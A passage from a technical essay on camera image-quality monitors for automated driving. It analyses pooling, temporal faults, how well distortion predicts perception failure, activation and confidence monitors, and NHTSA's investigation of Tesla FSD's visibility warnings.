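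(239 × 0.10 + 0.90) / 240 = 0.103

Suppose this average has a standard deviation of 0.02 across clean images. The blocked cell then shifts it by only a sixth of a standard deviation. With a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would warn on only about 1.5% of the frames with a blocked cell. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can easily hide a distant pedestrian.

CoDI-IQA replaces the plain average with a weighted one. One branch of the network gives each position a score *s*, another gives it a weight *w*, and the result is

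overall score = sum of (*s* × *w*) / sum of *w*

If the blocked cell has a weight of 50 and the others have a weight of 1, the score in the example rises to 0.24, far above the normal variation. But the network has to learn to give damaged areas a high weight. CoDI-IQA learns its weights from human ratings, and people may not mind a small smear near the edge of a photograph, even if a pedestrian might appear there.

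Using the highest value in the grid would catch the blocked cell at 0.90 wherever it was, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each clean cell had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 21% of clean images would contain at least one cell that did. A map of the damage that persists over several frames, like those from the soiling monitors, avoids both missed blockages and false alarms better than any single number.

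The low scores for local blocks in the TID2013 test are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the training data contained no such blocks, which could also explain the scores. We can therefore only infer from the arithmetic how much recall a driving monitor loses through averaging.

### Faults that show only over time

A camera that deteriorates slowly may never produce a frame that looks clearly worse than the one before. The risk of missing the decline is greatest for monitors that update their baseline for a normal image. Suppose a sharpness score falls by 0.1% a day, and the monitor compares each day's score with the average of the previous 30 days. Each new score is only about 1.5% below that average, even though the score falls by about 31% in a year.

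This failure is also inferred. The closest measurement is a heating and cooling test by Wan and colleagues, which found no significant gradual loss of sharpness. That result is reassuring about one cause of ageing, but *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* also lists scratches and contaminant build-up during use, which a heating test would not reproduce.

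A fixed reference from when the camera was new would reveal a slow decline. The car could compare images of the same test chart at every service, or track the camera's noise level. Because noise at a given gain varies little with exposure time, a lasting increase at the same gain and temperature would suggest that the sensor has changed. A few frames taken in darkness are enough to measure the read noise.

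No monitor that scores each image on its own can detect a frozen frame, because the repeated image is undamaged and gets the same score as before. A monitor that compares several frames can detect the repetition, but how quickly it does so would have to be measured by experiment.

Noise makes a frozen image fairly simple to detect. Two live frames of a motionless scene still differ because the random noise is new each time. With independent noise of 2 levels, a pixel has only about a 14% chance of repeating its value exactly, so even 1,000 pixels will practically never all repeat unless the image is frozen. This check works even when the car is waiting at a junction, where a comparison based on movement fails. The software should check the frames before compression, which can remove faint noise or add small differences to a repeated image. It should also ignore clipped areas, since these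 stay the same in live frames too.

Time stamps and frame counters offer a second check, but a sequence of repeated frames looks normal if the driver software gives each one a new time stamp. A counter that the image sensor writes into each frame would stop increasing when the image froze and skip numbers when frames were lost.

### Clean scenes that look distorted

Some clean scenes look like distorted ones, so a trained network may confuse the two. Gravel has fine grain like noise, a pale wall close to the camera has low contrast like mist, and an unlit road is as dark as an underexposed picture. Aher's network gave two clean night clips very low health scores, which is some direct evidence of this confusion in dark scenes. For gravel and pale walls, the risk is inferred from how similar the images are.

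Monitors that look for out-of-distribution images, those unlike the training data, have a related and better documented problem. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such methods rated clean images of unfamiliar scenes as unlikely and degraded images as comparatively normal. The clusters that Li and colleagues found suggest a similar risk for quality networks. If a network groups good images by the photograph they came from, a clean scene unlike any of those photographs does not clearly fit any group.

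Information about the scene's content can help. In the CoDI-IQA experiments, a version that used only distortion features had a rank correlation of 0.69 on the real photographs in CLIVE. Adding a branch that recognises content raised this to 0.81. On a synthetic set, the correlation stayed about the same, going from 0.90 to 0.89. A monitor with such a branch could learn that grain is normal on gravel but not on a smooth car door, though it would need many clean pictures of gravel labelled as undistorted.

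Training on night pictures also seems to work. On 2,240 real night photographs, CoDI-IQA reached a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings after training on pictures from the same collection, compared with 0.74 for BRISQUE. A network can therefore rank night images roughly as people do, but this result doesn't include a false alarm rate for dark roads.

Other measurements can settle cases where the image is ambiguous. When the car is stationary, subtracting one frame from the next removes the gravel texture but leaves the noise. If the gravel has a standard deviation of 12 and the noise 3, a single frame has a standard deviation of about 12.4, mostly from texture. The difference between two frames has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2, and dividing by √2 gives the correct noise level of 3. A lidar or parking sensor can show that a pale surface is a wall two metres away. If a picture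 is dark and the exposure time and gain are both at their limits, the street is probably dark. If either is not, the camera's exposure control may have failed.

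## Whether a detected distortion means the perception model will fail

A distorted image and a perception failure often occur together, but either can occur without the other. That leaves four cases:

| | Perception correct | Perception wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image distorted | Faint banding crosses the picture, and the object detector still finds the car ahead. | Thick fog hides a pedestrian, and the object detector draws no box. |
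| Image clean | On a clear day, the object detector finds every car and pedestrian. | In bright sunshine, the object detector misses an overturned lorry. |

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* includes the overturned lorry as an example, along with a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on images of people in winter clothes. These images can be sharp and well exposed, so a distortion monitor has no distortion to detect. Conversely, Aher's monitor warned on all twelve distortions in its test, but only seven made the object detector fail.

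Suppose 1,000 frames fall into the four cases as follows:

| | Perception correct | Perception wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image distorted | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Image clean | 880 | 20 | 900 |

A monitor that warns on every distorted frame and no clean one has a recall of 100%, a false alarm rate of zero and an AUROC of 1 for detecting distortion. As a predictor of failure, the same monitor catches 30 of the 50 failures (60%), warns on 70 of the 950 correct frames (7%) and has an AUROC of 0.76. The perception model is correct on 70 of the 100 frames that trigger a warning.

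These figures depend on the perception model. Better distortion detection can't improve them, because the detection is already perfect. If engineers retrained the model so that it failed on only 5 of the distorted frames, the car would be safer, but the monitor's recall for failures would drop to 5 out of 25, or 20%, and only 5% of its warnings would coincide with a failure.

Grading distortion by severity can reduce false alarms. If all 30 failures on distorted frames occurred among the 40 most severely distorted frames, and a monitor warned only on those 40, three quarters of its warnings would be correct. It would still miss the 20 failures on clean frames.

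### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches in the model it protects. They criticize monitors that look for out-of-distribution images, but the criticism applies equally to distortion monitors. They define a model's scope as all the inputs on which its output is correct. A perfect monitor warns on exactly the inputs outside that scope. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, so they may need different warnings.

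One argument is that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" begins. In one experiment, a classifier's accuracy on small photographs fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at twice the brightness, 55% at three times and 38% at four times. It is unclear whether a monitor should warn at twice the brightness, since the classifier still gets four out of five pictures right.

On the same figures, with equal numbers of original and brightened photographs, a perfect brightness monitor would catch 76% of the classifier's errors at twice the brightness, but only 20% of its warnings would coincide with an error. At four times the brightness, these percentages would rise to 91% and 62%.

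Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on 27 sets of unusual images and two network designs, using the known labels to simulate a perfect detector. When the unusual images showed objects from unfamiliar classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more when the images were brightened, blurred, pixelated or altered by an attacker, and in those tests it also rejected many correct answers.

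Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. A method called Outside-the-Box was the most cautious when they counted classifier errors, but not when they counted out-of-distribution images. A developer who chose a monitor by the usual test could therefore pick the wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set warning thresholds, uses the same criterion as Guérin and colleagues.

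The experiments used classifiers, which give each picture one label that is either right or wrong. An object detector may find nine of the ten cars in a driving frame, so someone has to decide which errors count. The survey of safety monitors, which shares several authors with this work, describes research in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. A car's monitor should probably be judged by the dangerous errors, which might not include missing a parked car on the far side of the road.

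### Image quality as a predictor of accuracy

The difference between distortion and failure would matter less if image quality closely tracked a perception model's accuracy. *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection* tested this on camera data for assisted and automated driving. The study correlated 17 quality measures with the average precision of object detection at increasing levels of compression.

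Several of the 17 image quality measures had correlations above 0.7 with the object detector's performance. IW-SSIM and DSS, which compare the damaged image with the original, exceeded 0.9. BRISQUE, which doesn't need the original, exceeded 0.97 after retraining on compressed data. The study concludes that the retrained BRISQUE is very suitable for predicting an object detector's performance.

That conclusion is safe only for compression, the one distortion in the study. As in Aher's tests, a high correlation is easy to obtain when the score and the precision both fall as severity increases. Adding a second distortion can weaken the correlation. For example, quality scores of 90, 70 and 50 might correspond to precisions of 80%, 70% and 60% under compression, but 80%, 79% and 78% under banding. The correlation would be 1 for each distortion separately but 0.61 for the combined data, and a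 score of 50 could mean a precision of 60% or 78%.

Average precision also summarises many images. A measure could predict it perfectly and still give no indication of which frame contains the missed pedestrian.

Compression does have one practical advantage over fog or dirt, which is that the undamaged original exists, if only briefly, inside the camera. A measure such as IW-SSIM could run there before the image leaves the camera. *Image Quality Assessment for Object Detection Performance in Surveillance Videos* proposes a measure for this kind of comparison that uses image features instead of human perception. It calculates the cosine similarity between the features of a losslessly compressed image and those of a lossy one:

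similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of features. If the features resemble those in the object detector, a change that the detector ignores hardly lowers the score. The paper also proposes a version that works without the original.

### Monitors fitted to the perception model

Another approach is to build the monitor around one perception model. The correct answer isn't available while the car is driving, so the monitor has to infer the model's errors from something it can observe. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists possible errors, which include missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, and getting an object's class or size wrong.

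One method is to run the perception model on labelled images, record its accuracy on each, and train a second network to predict that accuracy. The second network can learn that the particular object detector it was trained on tolerates banding but not grey pictures, and perhaps that it struggles with certain clean scenes. The survey describes a robot that hands control to a human operator when the predicted accuracy is low, and a monitor for cars that learned from earlier occasions when the automation disengaged. Training needs plenty of labelled failures, which are scarce if the perception model is good, and engineers have to retrain the second network whenever they update it.

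Output confidence is much cheaper, because most perception models already calculate it. A classifier produces a raw score *x* for each class and usually converts the scores with the softmax function:

probability of class *i* = exp(*xᵢ*) / sum of exp(*xⱼ*) over all classes

Softmax converts a network's raw class scores into probabilities, so scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.997. The probabilities always sum to 1 over the classes the network knows, so an image that belongs to none of them can still get a high probability for one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability above 0.95.

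Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 3, the probability in the example falls from 0.997 to 0.81. In the clothing experiment, the same constant and a cut-off of 0.6 removed a large part of the clothing pictures while maintaining performance on digits.

In an object detector, confidence belongs to a box, so it can't reveal a pedestrian who has none.

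A third kind of monitor examines the activations inside the network. The one in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records which neurons in a layer near the output are active (above zero). Five neurons with the values 1.3, 0, 0.2, 0 and 2.0 give the pattern 10101. After training, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images, grouped by class. In operation, it warns if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the class the network chose.

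Few new images exactly match a stored pattern, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. For example, if 10111 is stored, 10101 differs from it in one neuron. Allowing more differences produces fewer warnings. The table below shows the results on handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1.19% of the time. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

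| Neurons allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Warnings that coincide with an error | Recall for errors | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

The strictest version of the monitor catches about two-thirds of the errors, but almost nine out of ten of its warnings are false. The most tolerant version rarely warns and misses five out of six errors. A similar monitor for stop signs warned on 33% of images when it required an exact match and on 4.6% when it allowed three differences. With three differences allowed, 55% of its warnings coincided with an error. None of these tests used distorted images.

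In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020), a network used camera images to plan a vehicle's path around a laboratory race track. A monitor warned when the network produced activation patterns that the training images had not covered. Small changes in daylight could produce such patterns, so the monitor could raise an alarm when nothing unusual had happened. Cheng regards a false alarm rate of 1% as unacceptable for automated driving. The best ordinary monitor had a rate of 0.62%.

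Cheng reduced false alarms by calculating, for each training image, the range of values that every neuron could take if the image changed by up to a chosen amount. If a neuron's range lies entirely above or below the threshold, the monitor stores the neuron as active or inactive. If the range crosses the threshold, the monitor accepts either state. This guarantees that no image within the chosen distance of a training image causes a warning. The false alarm rate fell to 0.125%, or about 135 false alarms an hour at 30 frames a second. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

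Because of this guarantee, the monitor would be certain to miss any very small change to a training image that misled the network. The track test also counted every dark or icy scene as deserving a warning, whether or not the planned path was wrong. Under Guérin and colleagues' criterion, the test therefore does not show how many errors the monitor caught.

### The case for an independent monitor

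An independent monitor checks only the image, so one monitor can serve several perception models that share a camera, and it doesn't need rebuilding when one of them changes. The survey describes this approach as effective if engineers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the model is reliable within them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds that an unusual activation pattern alone does not reveal whether the image was bad or the network misread a good one.

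Dario and colleagues compared both approaches on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The independent monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and warned if any was extreme compared with the training images. The activation monitor stored the range of values near the network's output for correct detections and warned when a new detection fell outside it. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. They also added synthetic distortions at three levels. The recall and false alarm rates below are calculated from their results.

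| Test images | Images with an error | Independent monitor: recall | Independent monitor: false alarms | Activation monitor: recall | Activation monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added distortion | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Fog, lowest level | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Fog, highest level | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Defocus, highest level | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
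| Noise, lowest level | 32% | 100% | almost 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, highest level | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Within each row, the independent monitor was about as likely to warn on a correct result as on an error. It detected the noise very well but did not indicate which noisy images would cause a failure. At the lowest noise level, it rejected nearly every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them.

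The monitor has some predictive value when conditions vary, because the network makes more errors on distorted images. In an equal mix of undistorted images and images with the strongest noise, the monitor's recall would be 84% and its false alarm rate 34%. With the weakest noise instead, the figures would be 69% and 56%. The monitor can therefore appear fairly useful or quite poor, depending on how much noise the testers add.

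The activation monitor did better on images without added distortion, where it had the same recall and fewer than half as many false alarms. Under strong noise and defocus, it was worse than guessing, probably because it checks the detections the network makes and so has nothing to check when the network misses a runway altogether. The noise also passes through the same layers the monitor relies on.

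Dario and colleagues recommend running the independent monitor first and the activation monitor on the remaining images. They accept the high rejection rate on distorted images because such images are rare. That is reasonable for their application, which covers only landings in clear daylight, but a car that drives at night regularly records noisy images. They also conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system.

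The two positions conflict only partly. Guérin and colleagues criticise one way of testing monitors, not a way of building them, and the runway experiment shows that testers can also count the errors an independent monitor catches. A manufacturer can reasonably use an independent monitor to decide when to wash the lens. If the manufacturer also claims that the monitor's warnings predict failures, that claim should be tested on the errors of the perception model in that car.

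### Lowering the detection threshold on poor images

A car could also respond to poor image quality without deciding whether the perception model has failed. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) lower a pedestrian detector's confidence threshold as the image gets worse. Object detectors normally use a fixed threshold and discard boxes whose confidence is below it. Lowering the threshold keeps more of the uncertain boxes, so the car misses fewer pedestrians but reacts to more false ones. Kees and colleagues assume that missing a pedestrian is generally the worse error.

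Their quality measure starts with twelve properties of the image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness, saturation and the shares of very bright and very dark pixels. A normalising flow then estimates how common that combination is in the training data. This is a reversible network that transforms the twelve values, here called *x*, into values *z* that follow a simple bell curve. The quality score is the log-likelihood

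*L* = ln |det *J*| − ½ ‖*z*‖² − (12/2) × ln(2π)

where *J* describes how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space around *x*. A high *L* means that many training images had similar properties. The flow needs no examples of distortion. In a small test on five images, *L* fell with all six distortions that Kees and colleagues simulated, which included noise, blur and dirt, though at very different rates. A flow that used features from a standard image network could not reliably detect any of them.

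The score sets the confidence threshold for each image:

threshold = ½ × tanh(0.15 × (*L* − 33)) + ½, but at most 0.7

An image with a score of 36 or more gets the maximum confidence threshold of 0.7. A score of 33 gives 0.5, a score of 28 gives 0.18 and a score of 23 gives 0.05. The detector would therefore discard a possible pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3 in the first two images and report it in the last two.

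Kees and colleagues compared the rule with a fixed threshold of 0.7 on driving images from BDD100K. With a YOLO detector, the rule raised average recall per image from 42.8% to 47.4% and lowered average precision per image (here the share of boxes that are correct) from 99.6% to 98.4%. With DETR, it raised recall from 60.5% to 62.7% and lowered precision from 36.6% to 34.9%. With YOLO, the rule detected more of the pedestrians in 377 images and reduced precision in 25.

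The gain is modest, and part of it may have little to do with distortion. A score of 33 is roughly the median for the training images, so about half of those ordinary images would get a threshold below 0.5, and any reduction from 0.7 tends to increase recall. Comparing the method with a lower fixed threshold that gave the same precision would show how much the quality score contributes. There is some evidence that the score helps, since the detector with the fixed threshold missed more pedestrians on images with low scores.

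For a completely corrupted image, the threshold approaches zero. Kees and colleagues point out that the detector would then always report a pedestrian and the car would never move. The score also describes the whole image, so a small patch of mud might barely change it. Even a threshold of zero can't recover a pedestrian if the detector produces no usable box for them, which is likely when mud hides the person completely.

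### Comparing a model's outputs on clean and noisy images

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examine whether a driving model's explanations can be used to detect that a distortion has affected it. The model, Alpamayo R1, takes camera images and produces a 64-point path for the next 6.4 seconds, with a short written reason for it. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, once with clean images and once with each of eight synthetic distortions. They treated any change in the explanation's wording between the clean and distorted versions as an alarm, and counted a case as unsafe if the path shifted by more than 5 metres.

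| Distortion | Unsafe cases | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Noise, standard deviation 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Noise, standard deviation 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Noise, standard deviation 70 | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| Darkening | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Brightening | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
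| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |

The alarm worked best under mild noise and light fog. Under the strongest noise, it missed more than a third of the unsafe cases and raised a false alarm in more than a quarter of the safe ones. About 85% of its alarms were correct, but 71% of all cases were unsafe, so an alarm that was always on would have been correct 71% of the time. The model's output described the lane ahead as clear in equally confident terms for damaged and clean images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the part of the model that generates explanations defaults to likely phrases when the image is poor.

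"Unsafe" is a strong word for what they measured. They calculate the shift as the square root of the summed squared distances over the whole path, so a path that moves by only 0.63 metres at each of its 64 points reaches the 5-metre limit. This definition does not support their claim that shifts above the limit are enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. The model's average error, measured against the path the car really took, rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres under the strongest noise. The shift also measures change rather than error, so a distorted image that improved the path could count as unsafe.

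The experiment also tested six simple filters that might repair the images. They reduced the shift by 9.8 metres in cases where it had exceeded 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a car should not filter every image. Some of this pattern could be regression to the mean, because cases chosen for extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again. If the harm is real, though, a false warning that triggers a repair could spoil a correct output.

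Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that a car on the road has no clean version of the image to compare with. The recall and false alarm rates therefore measure how closely changes in the explanation correspond to changes in the path, not how well a working monitor would perform. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre graphics card.

They propose two substitutes for the clean image. A small network could learn from the paired results to predict, using only the explanation, whether the shift is large. Or the car could compare explanations from consecutive frames and flag an abrupt change when the scene has stayed the same. That might reveal a sudden fault, but in steady fog the model could give the same wrong explanation in every frame, and the comparison would not detect the error.

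## Warning early enough: the Tesla visibility investigation

A monitor that predicts perception failures perfectly is useless if its warnings come too late. After the first bad image, the monitor has to score it, confirm the result over several frames and trigger an alert. The driver or the car then has to react. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system warns drivers in time when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras' view.

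### From a bad frame to the brakes

Aher's monitor scores an image in 2.3 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. A car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) moves 7 centimetres in that time. Confirming a warning takes much longer. If the monitor has to warn continuously for half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second, before the car alerts the driver, the car travels 15 metres before any alert.

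The driver then has to react and brake. Vassilev and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second, which adds 30 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, roughly the rate implied by their stopping distance on dry asphalt, adds 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres. The car therefore needs about 109 metres to stop after the first bad frame. One second is optimistic for somebody who has been supervising an automated system and may have to look up and work out what is wrong. With a three-second reaction time, the total is 169 metres.

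A shorter confirmation rule saves distance but lets more false warnings through. Take a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate, which amounts to 36 seconds of false warnings an hour, and suppose these come in 144 bursts with an average length of a quarter of a second. If the burst lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share of bursts that last longer than *t* seconds is exp(−*t*/0.25), which gives these results:

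| Confirmation time | Distance at 30 metres a second | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 144 |
| 0.1 seconds | 3 m | 97 |
| 0.2 seconds | 6 m | 65 |
| 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 19 |
| 1 second | 30 m | 2.6 |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 0.05 |

Shortening the rule from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds saves 9 metres but more than triples the false alerts. The result in the last row is unrealistically good, because on a real road some false warnings last longer than two seconds.

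Requiring an unbroken run of warnings can also delay correct alerts by more than the nominal half second. Suppose a layer of dust makes the monitor warn on each frame independently with a probability of 90%. The chance that it warns on all of the first 15 frames is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, and the average wait for 15 in a row is about 39 frames, or 1.3 seconds. On average, the car then travels 39 metres before the alert instead of 15. A rule that requires 12 warnings in the last 15 frames would trigger within half a second 94% of the time. It would also let through more false warnings, so engineers would have to compare the two rules on recorded drives.

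How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the view gets worse. In fog that thickens over several minutes, half a second is negligible, and the monitor's ability to detect faint fog matters more. If the car comes over a hill into low sun or drives into a dust cloud, the view can go from clear to unusable in a few frames, and the car travels another 3 metres with every tenth of a second of delay.

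### What NHTSA found and what Tesla says

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. It uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor to recognise when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this monitor the degradation detection system.

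NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. According to *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, the inquiry would examine whether FSD could detect and respond appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical investigation. By then, the focus had moved from how FSD drives in poor visibility to whether its monitor detects the problem and leaves the driver enough time to respond.

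The agency gave its reasons in two summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The inquiry now covered nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. It also covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, partly because it now included newer models.

The defect NHTSA alleges is that FSD's monitor fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The agency has not determined that the vehicles have this defect, and its findings so far concern individual crashes. In those it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses. In each of these additional crashes, the perception model failed too, either losing track of a vehicle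 ahead or never detecting it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, so it presumably would not have affected the other six. "Affected" could also mean only that the warning would have come earlier, without preventing the crash.

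When NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concern nevertheless covers the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", according to its summary opening the analysis. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

Nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because crash reports leave out the cases where a timely warning led the driver to slow down and no crash happened. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

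NHTSA's list of owner complaints behind the upgraded inquiry, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), has no entries. The absence of complaints is only weak evidence that the monitor works, because a driver who gets no warning may never realise there should have been one.

The case also doesn't test how well a monitor detects sensor noise, because glare, fog and airborne dust change the light before it reaches the sensor. A monitor could estimate noise perfectly and still fail in all nine crashes. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent FSD from properly classifying objects or the path ahead, regardless of how the image looks. Ordinary rain and darkness may therefore not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

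### What outsiders still lacked in July 2026

In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for most of the figures needed to judge a monitor. These included the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for both the old monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe", and an update called the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA also asked how many examples in each set show fog, glare or airborne dust.

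The number of examples limits how much a test can prove. If the test set contained 20 independent dust clouds and the monitor detected all of them, its true recall could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). With 300 dust clouds and no misses, the lower limit would be 99%.

NHTSA also requested the counts of correct warnings, false warnings, missed cases and correctly accepted cases, and the threshold for a warning. The four counts give recall and the false alarm rate. The threshold helps show whether a rise in recall between versions comes from a better monitor or only a lower threshold.

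NHTSA also asked which updates since April 2023 had reduced false detections and needless braking or slowing related to poor visibility, and whether those updates had caused the system to miss more real cases. Raising a threshold to stop false alarms carries that risk, though the request is not evidence that Tesla's updates had this effect.

To find out where time is lost, NHTSA asked for four intervals, for each condition and severity that makes FSD hand control to the driver:

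- from the moment an obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from the first detection until the alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

The first interval is the easiest to overlook. A monitor might alert the driver 0.2 seconds after it detects fog, but if detection takes ten seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second will have travelled 300 metres by then. This monitor would look fast if a company reported only the time from detection to alert.

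NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise. In those conditions, the delay between the view becoming obscured and the alert has no upper limit, and a shorter confirmation rule would not reduce it.

The design of the alert affects how quickly the driver reacts. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and what studies it had done of the effect on safety. A silent alert works only if the driver looks at the screen. If the driver notices it two seconds later than they would have noticed a chime, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels another 60 metres, four times the distance it covers during the half-second confirmation period. Tesla may have wanted to reduce annoyance from frequent alerts, but the letter gives no reason for the change.

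Drivers' beliefs about the system may matter as well. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess the accuracy of 15 public statements, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to prepare for a handover in fog.

### Direct photon-counting

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has not confirmed this. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description of the capability, all results from tests in reduced visibility, and the hardware and software versions that use it. NHTSA also asks whether the cars in the crashes had the capability and whether it would have helped them.

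The name is not very informative, because every digital camera sensor in effect counts photons. It may mean that FSD now works from raw sensor readings instead of processed images. That could help with glare, because raw data still contain detail in very bright and very dark areas that an image signal processor can discard. But it would not recover clipped pixels, and no way of reading the sensor could restore light from a distant car that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens.

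### Tesla's reply

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the 24 requests. On 5 August it asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those to 23 September. The eight include the requests about photon-counting, the details of each crash, the alert thresholds and reducing needless braking. The 12 August deadline still applied to the data on training sets and warning counts, the four time intervals, the conditions the system cannot recognise, and the reasons for the yellow alert.

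A search found no public answer from Tesla and no filing later than that memo. Tesla may well have answered confidentially, because much of the file is not public. In August 2025, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version existed. In a letter of 9 March, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked for the same protection for all marked information on eight reported incidents. The trucking magazine Land Line reported in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

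The regulator may therefore learn the monitor's recall and false alarm rate while independent researchers do not. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027. The agency then either closes the case or seeks a safety recall.

### What the international rules require

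ISO 21448, published in 2022, is an international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, typically a working camera facing a low sun. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken row of pixels. Manufacturers who follow ISO 21448 are supposed to identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risk, and keep looking for conditions they have not thought of. The standard describes a process but sets no minimum recall or maximum time to an alert, so two manufacturers can both follow it and build monitors of very different quality.

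UN Regulation 157 is more specific, but it covers only automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in certain conditions without the driver having to watch the road. These systems must detect environmental conditions that shorten their sensors' range and compensate for them, for instance by not switching on, slowing the car or returning control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It may begin the manoeuvre at once if there is a severe failure.

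A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. FSD does not fall under this regulation, because its driver has to supervise constantly and the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. A supervising driver should need less notice than one who is allowed to look away, but an alert immediately before a crash is too late for either.

### What the car can do besides warn

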